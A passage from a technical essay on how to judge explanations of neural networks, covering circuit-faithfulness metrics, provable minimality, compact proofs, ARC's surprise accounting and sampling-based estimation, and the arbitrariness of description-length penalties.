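where C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections and both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when the circuits perform the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower when they match the network, and 0 is a perfect score. In the example with contributions of 3, 2 and −1, faithfulness is 0, 0.75, 1.25 and 1 as the circuit grows. Joining these points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.83, and doing the same for the distances from 1 gives a CMD of 0.33.

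Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the network does on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, gives the same advice. A circuit can have a high CPR without being faithful to the model. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), an entry to the competition, reports a CPR of 5.6 for the language model Gemma-2 on indirect objects, which means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, favoured the right name more than five times as strongly as the model did.

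Replacing a cut-off with an area does not remove the choice of size, because the area gives some sizes more weight than others. An integral over k treats each percentage point of connections equally, so half the weight falls on circuits that keep more than half the network. With the benchmark's ten sizes and the trapezoidal rule it uses to add them up, the weights are:

| Share of connections kept | Weight in the score |
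|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five sizes) | 3% |
| 5% and 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

The complete network, which always has a faithfulness of 1, gets a quarter of the weight, so random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75 instead of 1. A method whose circuits were useless when they kept up to 2% of the connections and perfect when they kept 5% or more would have a CMD of about 0.03, which is EAP-IG's score for GPT-2 on indirect objects. In GPT-2 small, 2% is 650 connections, nearly ten times the size of the circuit that ACDC found for comparing numbers. The benchmark therefore gives little information about circuits small enough for someone to read.

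Elimadi's two models show that the weighting can change the result. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of the circuit's size counts equally, Elimadi found a larger area under the curve for the standard model (0.87 out of a possible 10.4) than for the adversarially trained one (0.60). On the linear axis that the benchmark uses, the same measurements give 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the adversarially trained one. A logarithmic axis suits someone who wants a short explanation, but it gives a lot of weight to circuits with only a few connections, which rarely work.

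Comparing circuit sizes also requires a common unit. Mueller and colleagues count a whole component as all of its outgoing connections, and part of a component as the corresponding fraction. Methods that select whole components do badly by this measure, with a CMD of 0.27 to 0.38 for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, because each component they add counts as many connections.

CMD also has a problem with connections that work against the right answer. The benchmark's usual method ranks connections by the absolute size of their scores, so strongly harmful ones enter the circuit early. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that correctly identifies these connections can therefore get a worse CMD. Their early inclusion may also explain why Elimadi's smallest circuits have negative faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues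 reserved a share of each circuit for helpful connections, but this lowered the CMD for GPT-2 only from 0.0308 to 0.0294. They also found that 9.1% of GPT-2's connections looked helpful in some samples of prompts and harmful in others.

CMD is still useful for comparing methods under identical conditions, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it that way for Llama 3.1. But CMD results may not carry over to small circuits. EAP-IG had the best average score in the benchmark. When Bayat Makou and colleagues limited it to circuits as small as ACDC's, however, it recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of their larger models, while ACDC recovered 79–99%. They suggest that choosing connections one by one can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces.

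### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

All these methods assume that, of two circuits with the same number of connections, the one with higher faithfulness is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this assumption. They ran four pruning methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models. For each task they gave every circuit the same size as one that earlier researchers had published. They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method in two ways:

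- Faithfulness was the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's on 100 prompts, with lower divergence counting as more faithful.
- Behaviour was, for most tasks, the share of 100 new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model.

The circuit with the better faithfulness score had the worse behaviour in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so faithfulness is informative but far from reliable. Choosing the circuit with the better faithfulness score in these pairs worsened behaviour by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. Some disagreement between faithfulness and behaviour is expected, because a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged.

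The mistakes were more serious when the researchers replaced the discarded connections' values with zeros. In a separate experiment, they made circuits for the number-comparison task by swapping connections in and out of the published one. Ranking these circuits by faithfulness put 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order when the replacement values came from other prompts, and 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misordered with zeros, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

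Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to "context distortion". The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals changes what they compute. A circuit may therefore score well because the replacements happen not to disrupt it. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had consistently ranked in the wrong order and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the order, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so this is stronger evidence that context can change the order than that it caused every mistake. Their measure of behaviour also replaces signals with values from other prompts, so it doesn't show how the circuit behaves in its normal surroundings.

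Circuits matched in size can all be too small. The published circuit for completing Python documentation has 24 connections and gave the model's answer on only 34% of the new prompts. None of the four methods averaged more than 37% at that size.

### Small circuits that the network does not use

A small, readable and accurate circuit can still misrepresent the network. Some of the clearest examples come from weight-sparse transformers, which are language models trained so that only a small fraction of their weights are nonzero. Researchers hoped these models would be easier to explain, and a replication confirmed they usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models with the same error on a task. But it also found several ways in which the circuits differed from the models.

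One test used a task the model had never learned, which was to produce "is" after a phrase with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 components for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Pruning can build a new mechanism out of the model's parts because it searches for any subset that gives the right output. The larger circuit for the nonsense task is somewhat reassuring, but 30 components is still very few.

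Circuits for real tasks had similar faults. For example, one attention head in the original model attended to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. After pruning, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because its remaining parts responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

A third test used sentences about two people, where the right pronoun matched the first person's gender. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. In 77 successful runs of the algorithm, many circuits assigned almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender. The full model was right about 81% of the time on those sentences, so it can't have been relying on this shortcut.

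These experiments used small models and simple tasks, and they are evidence against the pruning method rather than against weight-sparse training. They also show that a researcher should not choose a procedure just because it gives smaller circuits at the same error. Replacing discarded components with zeros usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, but possibly because zeros made it easier to find mechanisms the model doesn't use. Testing a circuit on prompts that differ from those used for pruning would expose some of these failures.

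### Provable minimality

Even when researchers have fixed a standard of faithfulness, pruning one connection at a time may not find the smallest circuit that meets it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality and give algorithms for reaching them. They illustrate the grades with a toy network of six components whose outputs combine by exclusive or, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. For inputs x₁ and x₂, the components compute:

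- v₁: x₂
- v₂ and v₃: x₁
- v₄ and v₅: x₁ exclusive-or x₂
- v₆: always 0

The duplicates cancel, so the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is impossible to remove alone | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Every component is impossible to remove alone | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
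| Subset-minimal | No group of components is removable | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Testing one component at a time can miss a smaller faithful circuit. In the locally minimal circuit, removing v₂ or v₃ alone makes the circuit unfaithful, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself.

A single pass of greedy pruning guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if the standard of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary measures can violate this condition. In Elimadi's adversarially trained model, a circuit with 2,000 connections meets a 95% standard, but a circuit with 4,000 connections that contains it does not.

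Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity with a stricter standard. The circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input in a continuous range and every set of replacement values that inputs in a second range could produce. The second range must include the first, and the sets must include those that mix values from different inputs. Software for verifying neural networks can check this standard mathematically instead of testing examples.

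Finding a cardinally minimal circuit, meaning the smallest possible faithful circuit, is harder. The algorithm looks for small groups of components whose removal always makes the circuit unfaithful. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so the size of the smallest set that meets this condition is a lower limit on the circuit's size. If that set is faithful, it is a cardinally minimal circuit. In the experiments, pruning sometimes produced a circuit as small as the lower limit.

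The experiments used small image-recognition networks because verification is slow. On handwritten digits, pruning with checks on samples took 0.3 seconds and produced circuits averaging 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of them stayed within the tolerance over the whole input range. Pruning with verified checks took about ten minutes and produced circuits averaging 15.8 neurons, all of which stayed within it.

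These guarantees hold only for the chosen tolerance δ, input range, replacement values and type of component. Any circuit that meets a smaller δ also meets a larger one, so raising δ never makes the smallest circuit larger. The proof rules out unnecessary parts, but gives no reason to prefer one δ to another.

A minimal circuit may also omit parts that the network uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Each is faithful alone, so any of the three stronger grades of minimality would exclude the pair. Wang and colleagues' own minimality criterion would accept the pair, because each circuit becomes necessary once the other is gone, and their completeness criterion requires it. A researcher who wants to predict the model's normal answers could keep either circuit, but one who wants to know what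 would happen if part of the model failed would need both.

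## Scoring an explanation by proof length or remaining surprise

Hadad and colleagues use proofs to check that a circuit stays within a tolerance. A proof about a network can also serve as the explanation. The proof's length measures the size of the explanation, and the gap between the performance it guarantees and the network's actual performance measures how much is left unexplained.

### Compact proofs

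Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with a small transformer that reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starts, and the copies gave the right answer for 99.92% of sequences on average. All the copies work in much the same way, with a single attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number smaller by one, and copies what it attends to. On the sequence 12, 50, 31, 49, for example, about 77% of the attention goes to 50.

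A proof here consists of a calculation on the weights and a general argument that the result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure its length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The longest proof is brute force, which runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest needs no calculation, because it proves only that the network is at least 0% accurate.

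Understanding the network makes intermediate proofs possible. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that the attention head and the path around it make separate contributions to the output. For example, the network must be right on the sequence 5, 9, 60, 20 if it is right on every sequence that ends in 20, has 60 as its largest number and otherwise contains only 5s or only 9s. So the proof only has to check combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming the worst order for each. "Sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking even these combinations, mostly by working out the worst case for each part of the network separately.

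| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,384 |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,192 |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2.1 million | 31.6% | 4,096 |
| Trivial | 0 | 0% | – |

Gross and colleagues round operations and dimensions to the nearest power of two. The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the structure the proof assumes. For brute force, that is one score for each of the 64 possible outputs on each of the 16.8 million sequences.

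The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. Moving to the next shorter proof reduces operations by only a further factor of 16 and loses 25 points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any causal explanation of a network, however it was found. But operations and accuracy have different units, so the test can rank two explanations only when one gives a proof that is both shorter and tighter.

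### Why unstructured errors loosen the bound

A proof has to allow for the unexplained parts taking whatever values would hurt the model's performance most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Circuit tests replace those parts with zeros or averages instead.

A proof that saves time by examining each part of a network separately can overstate the error, even when the real error is small. Suppose two parts both respond to the last number in the sequence. If that number is 7, the first part changes the right answer's score by −3 and the second by +2. If it is 8, the two changes are swapped. The true change is −1 either way, but the proof must allow for −3 from each part, a total of −6.

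The problem grows with the number of errors. If 100 independent errors each add or subtract 1, their sum falls outside the range from -40 to 40 less than once in 10,000 cases, but the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem with the matrix that determines attention. Its strongest component, the tendency to attend to larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a single trend describes the matrix very well. However, when they separately simplified each of the matrices whose product forms this one and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

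Among proofs that approximated attention by a single trend, bounds tended to be tighter for networks where the approximation was more accurate, although the R² was only 0.41 in the clearest case. A tight bound is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is harder to interpret, because the explanation may leave out something important or only noise that nobody can prove harmless.

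### Surprise accounting

For this reason, ARC, which supported the work on compact proofs, considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks and proposes heuristic explanations instead. These assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and their conclusions change if someone points out more. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate as long as nobody knows of a pattern in them. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees.

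A heuristic explanation guarantees nothing, so its score can't depend on a guarantee. ARC's alternative is surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. The surprise of the explanation counts the facts in it that hold for no apparent reason, and the surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is. These two quantities correspond to a proof's length and the looseness of its bound, but both are in bits, so they can be added without choosing a penalty. A fact with two equally likely alternatives adds one bit to the explanation, so it is worth including if it removes more than one bit of surprise elsewhere.

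ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each combine all eight inputs using seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate joins the halves. There are also NOT gates in various places. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

1. With no explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.
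2. The final gate is an OR, which is a one-bit fact. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits remain.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. At the eight places where inputs enter, a NOT gate is present in one half exactly when it is absent in the other, and at the seven later places the halves match. This takes 15 more bits to state. If the AND and OR gates were random, the two halves' outputs would then have a correlation of −0.125. The final gate would output TRUE with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits.
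4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, just as "not A or not B" is the negation of "A and B". One of the two must be TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| Facts in the explanation | Explanation, bits | Remaining, bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
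| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Stating the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and removes 15.08, so by itself it is barely worth including. But it allows the last fact, which takes 7 more bits, to remove all the remaining 91. Someone who added one fact at a time and stopped when the gains became negligible would have ended at 107 bits. Greedy pruning of circuits can go wrong in the same way.

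### When an explanation is complete

A total of 23 bits is better than 107, but an even better explanation might exist. ARC's stopping rule compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better one.

In the example, the circuit's designer chose the gates in the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half and joined the two halves with an OR gate. The copying and joining fixed 23 binary choices. A random circuit would match all 23 about once in 8 million tries, so the designer applied 23 bits of optimisation. This equals the total surprise, so the explanation is complete.

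For a trained network, the rule would limit an explanation's assumed components, the facts it uses without accounting for them. Training selects the weights to perform well, so some facts about them hold only because of training. An explanation may assume as many bits of such facts as training put into the weights. If it needs more, it has probably missed a common cause of some of them. Under the same rule, ARC accepts even an explanation as long as a lookup table as good enough if a network has memorised unrelated facts and nobody can find an explanation with lower total surprise.

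### The difference from description length

ARC notes that total surprise closely resembles BIC, and it resembles minimum description length (MDL) at least as closely. When asked about this, ARC researcher Jacob Hilton replied that the methods share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. MDL and BIC are used to choose a model for a set of data, while surprise accounting is used to evaluate an explanation of a model that is already fixed.

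Hilton used the circuit to illustrate the difference. The natural data set would be the 256 inputs, each labelled TRUE. MDL would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE (or "x₁ or not x₁", if it had to contain gates). This circuit describes the outputs perfectly but doesn't explain why the original 15 AND and OR gates produce them.

Surprise accounting rules out such substitutes by requiring the explanation to be about the actual weights. MDL could be applied to the weights as well as the outputs, but the description would then have to cover every accidental detail of the circuit, including the random choices in the top half that are irrelevant to why the output is always TRUE.

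### Three small networks

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* applied the stopping rule to trained networks. The collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number x at a time and update a list of d hidden values h:

h_new = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x).

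After the last number, a third matrix turns h into a score for each position. A network with d hidden values and sequences of length n therefore has d² + d + nd parameters.

The smallest one that ARC analysed has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, it is enough for the right coefficient to be larger. In the other two, which contain the line where x₀ = x₁, the coefficients have to be almost equal. ARC counted the surprise as follows:

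- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and for whether each of the four entries of W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, where the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹

The calculation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC judges that this "plausibly matches" the optimisation in training, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. More than half the total comes from two coincidences that the explanation includes but does not derive. The stopping rule allows this, but ARC based its judgement on an argument about what training had to do and did not measure the bits of optimisation.

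The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking each region separately would no longer count as understanding, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, the most that training could have put there. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the checks needed, and believes it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of the network, though it says this is less clear than for the smaller one.

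The method failed on a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden values do. Several of them track the largest number seen so far, leaving out one recent number. Such maxima are useful for the task because, when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. ARC used this principle to build its own network with 22 hidden values, which is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But most of the other 11 hidden values in the trained network have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of its own design. It also had no way to handle the accumulated approximation errors, so it could not estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights.

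One reader who commented on *AlgZoo* has since found a formula for four of the hidden values in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with an R² of 0.992. Another found that removing almost any hidden value greatly reduced the network's accuracy, so the unexplained ones matter too. ARC asked whether this second analysis could yield an estimate of the accuracy. The reader replied with a partial analysis of how the network combines its steps, but did not give an estimate.

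An R² of 0.992 would be an excellent score for a dictionary or a circuit, but it is only a start under surprise accounting, because the reader fitted the formula's coefficients to the network's activity. An explanation would have to derive the coefficients from the weights or count the bits needed to specify them.

### Reference classes and bits of optimisation

Any measure of surprise needs a reference class, the set of alternatives that could have occurred. Assigning one bit of surprise to the final OR gate assumes that AND and OR gates are equally common. If 90% of gates were ORs, the surprise would be only 0.15 bits.

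The choice of reference class can change the result completely. The initial 256 bits come from treating the circuit's outputs as 256 separate coin tosses. Suppose the reference class is instead random circuits of the same shape. In one of every 128 such circuits, the top half is FALSE for only a single input. The bottom half has an even chance of being TRUE for that input, and the final gate has an even chance of being an OR. The two halves can also swap roles, so at least one random circuit in 260 always outputs TRUE. The surprise before any explanation is then at most about 8 bits, less than the 23-bit total for ARC's best explanation.

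Hilton has said that ARC wants to allow several reference classes, including subjective ones that match no precise probability distribution, and that much of the accounting remains ambiguous or informal. A related difficulty is that anyone who looks at enough possible patterns will find a coincidence. In a discussion of another ARC conjecture, Hilton suggests using the length of the statement to correct for this. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, we should expect about ten of them to occur.

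It is just as hard to count the bits of optimisation. The circuit's designer fixed 23 choices, but someone who drew random circuits until one always output TRUE would have applied about 8 bits at most. The allowance thus depends on how the circuit came about, which nobody can read off the finished circuit. (The random search would almost always have found a simpler circuit than this one.)

For trained networks, the possible answers are even further apart. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. In principle, a short program and a random seed specify it completely. The allowance for unexplained facts would be tiny if we measured it by the length of that program, but it could be enormous if we measured it by how rarely random weights play so well. The number of bits in the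 weights is an upper limit, but that is 16 billion bits for a network with a billion 16-bit weights.

### Error for a given amount of computation

ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding, but in practice it now mostly measures how accurately an explanation predicts a network's average behaviour for a given amount of computation. This measure is easier to work with and closer to ARC's intended use of estimating the probability of rare and dangerous outputs. For rare events, ARC was already considering objectives other than surprise accounting when it published the Boolean circuit.

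The new standard also has an obvious benchmark. Anyone can run a network on N random inputs and average the results, and the expected squared error is then the variance of the output divided by N. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that understanding a network is always at least as good. According to this "matching sampling principle", every type of network has an estimation algorithm, and every setting of the weights has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that the algorithm, given the explanation:

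- needs no more computation than N runs of the network, up to a constant factor
- has an expected squared error no larger than that of N random samples
- is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network

An explanation could satisfy the first two conditions by just stating the answer. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to answer a family of questions about the network, and averages its accuracy over a random choice of question.

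Knowing the structure behind a rare output can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its probability. Suppose an output is dangerous only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Detecting such an output by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply them.

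The principle also gives a different answer to what an explanation may leave out. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but depends on only the first ten, and outputs TRUE for 49% of the 1,024 ways to set those ten. Chance could easily produce a deviation of one percentage point from an even split, so there is nothing to explain. According to ARC, the explanation should say that only ten inputs matter and leave out the 49%. The algorithm can find that figure by checking all 1,024 cases, or estimate it by checking as many as its budget allows. An explanation can therefore leave out accidental facts without making the estimate worse, provided there is enough computation to work them out.

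The principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not managed to define formally. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a mechanistic algorithm's initial estimate of the average output is 0, and 100 inputs then all give 1. The algorithm may raise its estimate only by the contribution of those 100 inputs, whereas a sampling algorithm would estimate the average as 1. A summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but that would first require a definition of "mechanistic".

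People do not have to be able to read these explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm will use it. Even the length limit may be too strict. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. About 200 bits may be enough to state the rules, but explaining one correlation could require describing how a particular pattern of 250 cells behaves.

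So far, the approach has worked best on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the activations, up to a chosen order K. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also estimated, with a relative error below 30%, probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation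 of Deep ReLU Activations*, has since carried a similar calculation through 32 layers of a random network, partly with learned corrections.

The statistics that Wu and colleagues drop are small because the weights are random. In a trained network, some of these statistics can be important, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, and the explanation would have to identify which to keep. ARC's best guess is that the explanation should do this by compressing the weights, perhaps using something like sophistication, a measure of how much of a string is structure rather than noise. But by mid-2026 ARC had no non-trivial example of a structured problem that it fully understood.

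Choosing which statistics to keep is a version of the original problem of choosing which components to admit. ARC plans to use a measure of explanation quality to determine how important each thing is to explain, within a fixed budget of computation. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that allocating this budget is crucial for explaining anything interesting, but that it seems extremely hard and nobody knows how to do it.

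## Whether any penalty is free of arbitrary choices

Every method of limiting an explanation's size has so far left the user something to choose, such as a noise variance, a code or a reference class. There is a general argument that this is unavoidable:

1. Any penalty on size requires a way to measure size, such as a language for writing explanations, a code or a prior.
2. No language, code or prior is the uniquely correct one.
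3. Changing the language can change which of two explanations is shorter.
4. How much an explanation may leave out therefore depends on someone's choice.

### How a change of language reverses a ranking

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in 1955, when he introduced the word "grue" for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler only because English has a word for it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if already observed, otherwise bleen".

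The same thing can happen with a description of a latent. Suppose a researcher tests a latent on 1,000 texts in French or English, 999 of them from before 2020. Call a text "frenglish" if it is French and from before 2020, or English and more recent. On the older texts, "fires on French" and "fires on frenglish" make the same predictions, two of which are wrong. The one recent text is English and the latent fires on it, so in total "French" has three exceptions and "frenglish" has two.

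Identifying an exception among 1,000 texts takes about 10 bits. Suppose one language has a basic word for French and another has one for frenglish, and that in both languages a basic word takes 5 bits and a compound definition takes 20.

| Description | Exceptions | Bits, first language | Bits, second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3 | 5 + 30 = 35 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Frenglish | 2 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 5 + 20 = 25 |

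The first language selects "French" and leaves three exceptions unexplained, while the second selects "frenglish" and leaves two.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same point about computer programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with different basic operations, the second program could be shorter. After ten zeros, a method that favours short programs could therefore predict either a zero or a one, depending on the programming language.

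### Penalties that do not depend on wording

Not every penalty needs a language. AIC counts adjustable parameters, and their number doesn't depend on what they are called. But neither description of the latent has any parameters, so under AIC only fit would matter, and a single text would be enough to select "frenglish". To prevent that, someone would have to leave "frenglish" off the list of candidates, which is also a choice.

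A fixed tolerance reduces the role of language by limiting how much an explanation can leave out, but the language can still affect what it leaves out. If the researcher permits three exceptions, both descriptions qualify, and the choice between them depends on the language. If the researcher permits two, only "frenglish" qualifies.

"Size" can also mean several things. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes the number of entities in an explanation, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. It notes that these measures may rank explanations differently. Counting entities requires deciding what counts as one, and description length depends on the background theory the reader already has.

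### The invariance theorem

The main mathematical reply is that the choice of language matters only up to a point. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For any two universal programming languages U and V, meaning languages that can express every computation, the invariance theorem states that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof is short. Anyone can write an interpreter for V in U and put it in front of a program written in V, which adds only the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction.

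In the example, the languages differ by 15 bits, the extra length of a compound definition, and more data can outweigh this difference. If the latent responds to French, each further recent text will probably add an exception to "frenglish". After three more exceptions, "frenglish" has five and takes 55 bits even in the second language, so "French" is the shorter explanation in both languages.

The constant can matter for readable explanations because they are short, although *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) calls it irrelevant for strings that are long enough. An interpreter of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits at 8 bits per character, while the best and worst accounts of ARC's logic circuit differ by only 233 bits. The constant can also be arbitrarily large. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to modify a language so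 that a very short program produces any chosen long string. If that string lists a network's weights, the complete copy becomes the shortest explanation of the network and leaves nothing out.

The theorem also applies only to shortest programs in universal languages. The codes that researchers use for SAEs are much more limited, so the differences between them can grow with the data. In the earlier comparison of two SAEs with equal error, numerical precision determined which one had the shorter description per token, so adding tokens would increase the gap in total length.

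### The search for a natural language

The constant would not matter if one language were natural in some mathematical sense. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find one by imagining computers that randomly emulate one another. Unnatural computers should be hard to emulate and therefore come up rarely, so a computer's long-run frequency would measure how natural it is. But Müller proved that no stable frequencies exist for the set of all computers, and suggests that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that accepting only languages with a short interpreter in some reference language just moves the choice to the reference language. Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), found it "doubtful that this can be done without explicit arbitrariness".

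More data can also reduce the effect of the choice of language. In Solomonoff prediction, which gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. However, no computer can calculate these predictions exactly, and Neth shows that computable approximations to them do not always converge. So the method apparently can't be both usable and independent of language in the long run.

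*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates an older argument by Hilary Putnam that shows why no usable method can do without assumptions. For any computable method of predicting the next bit of a sequence, a computer can generate a sequence that the method never learns to predict. At each step, the computer calculates the method's prediction and outputs a bit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. Every usable method therefore works on some sequences and fails on others, and its user has to assume that the world supplies sequences on which it works.

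These results support the claim that no language is correct for all purposes, but some languages may still be better than others for a particular purpose.

### Where a larger model stops paying

Kolmogorov also proposed a way to separate structure from noise without setting a penalty. As Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, explain, a model of a string x is a finite set S that contains x. The model leaves open which member of the set x is, and stating this takes log₂|S| bits. The structure function gives the smallest number of bits left open by any model with a complexity of at most α:

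h(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }.

Suppose x records 1,000 coin tosses with 200 heads and no other pattern. The lengths in the table are approximate and exclude the bits needed to state the number of tosses.

| Model | Bits in the model | Bits left open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1,000 tosses | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exactly 200 heads | 10 | 717 | 727 |
| Also which half of the list of such sequences | 11 | 716 | 727 |
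| The exact sequence | 727 | 0 | 727 |

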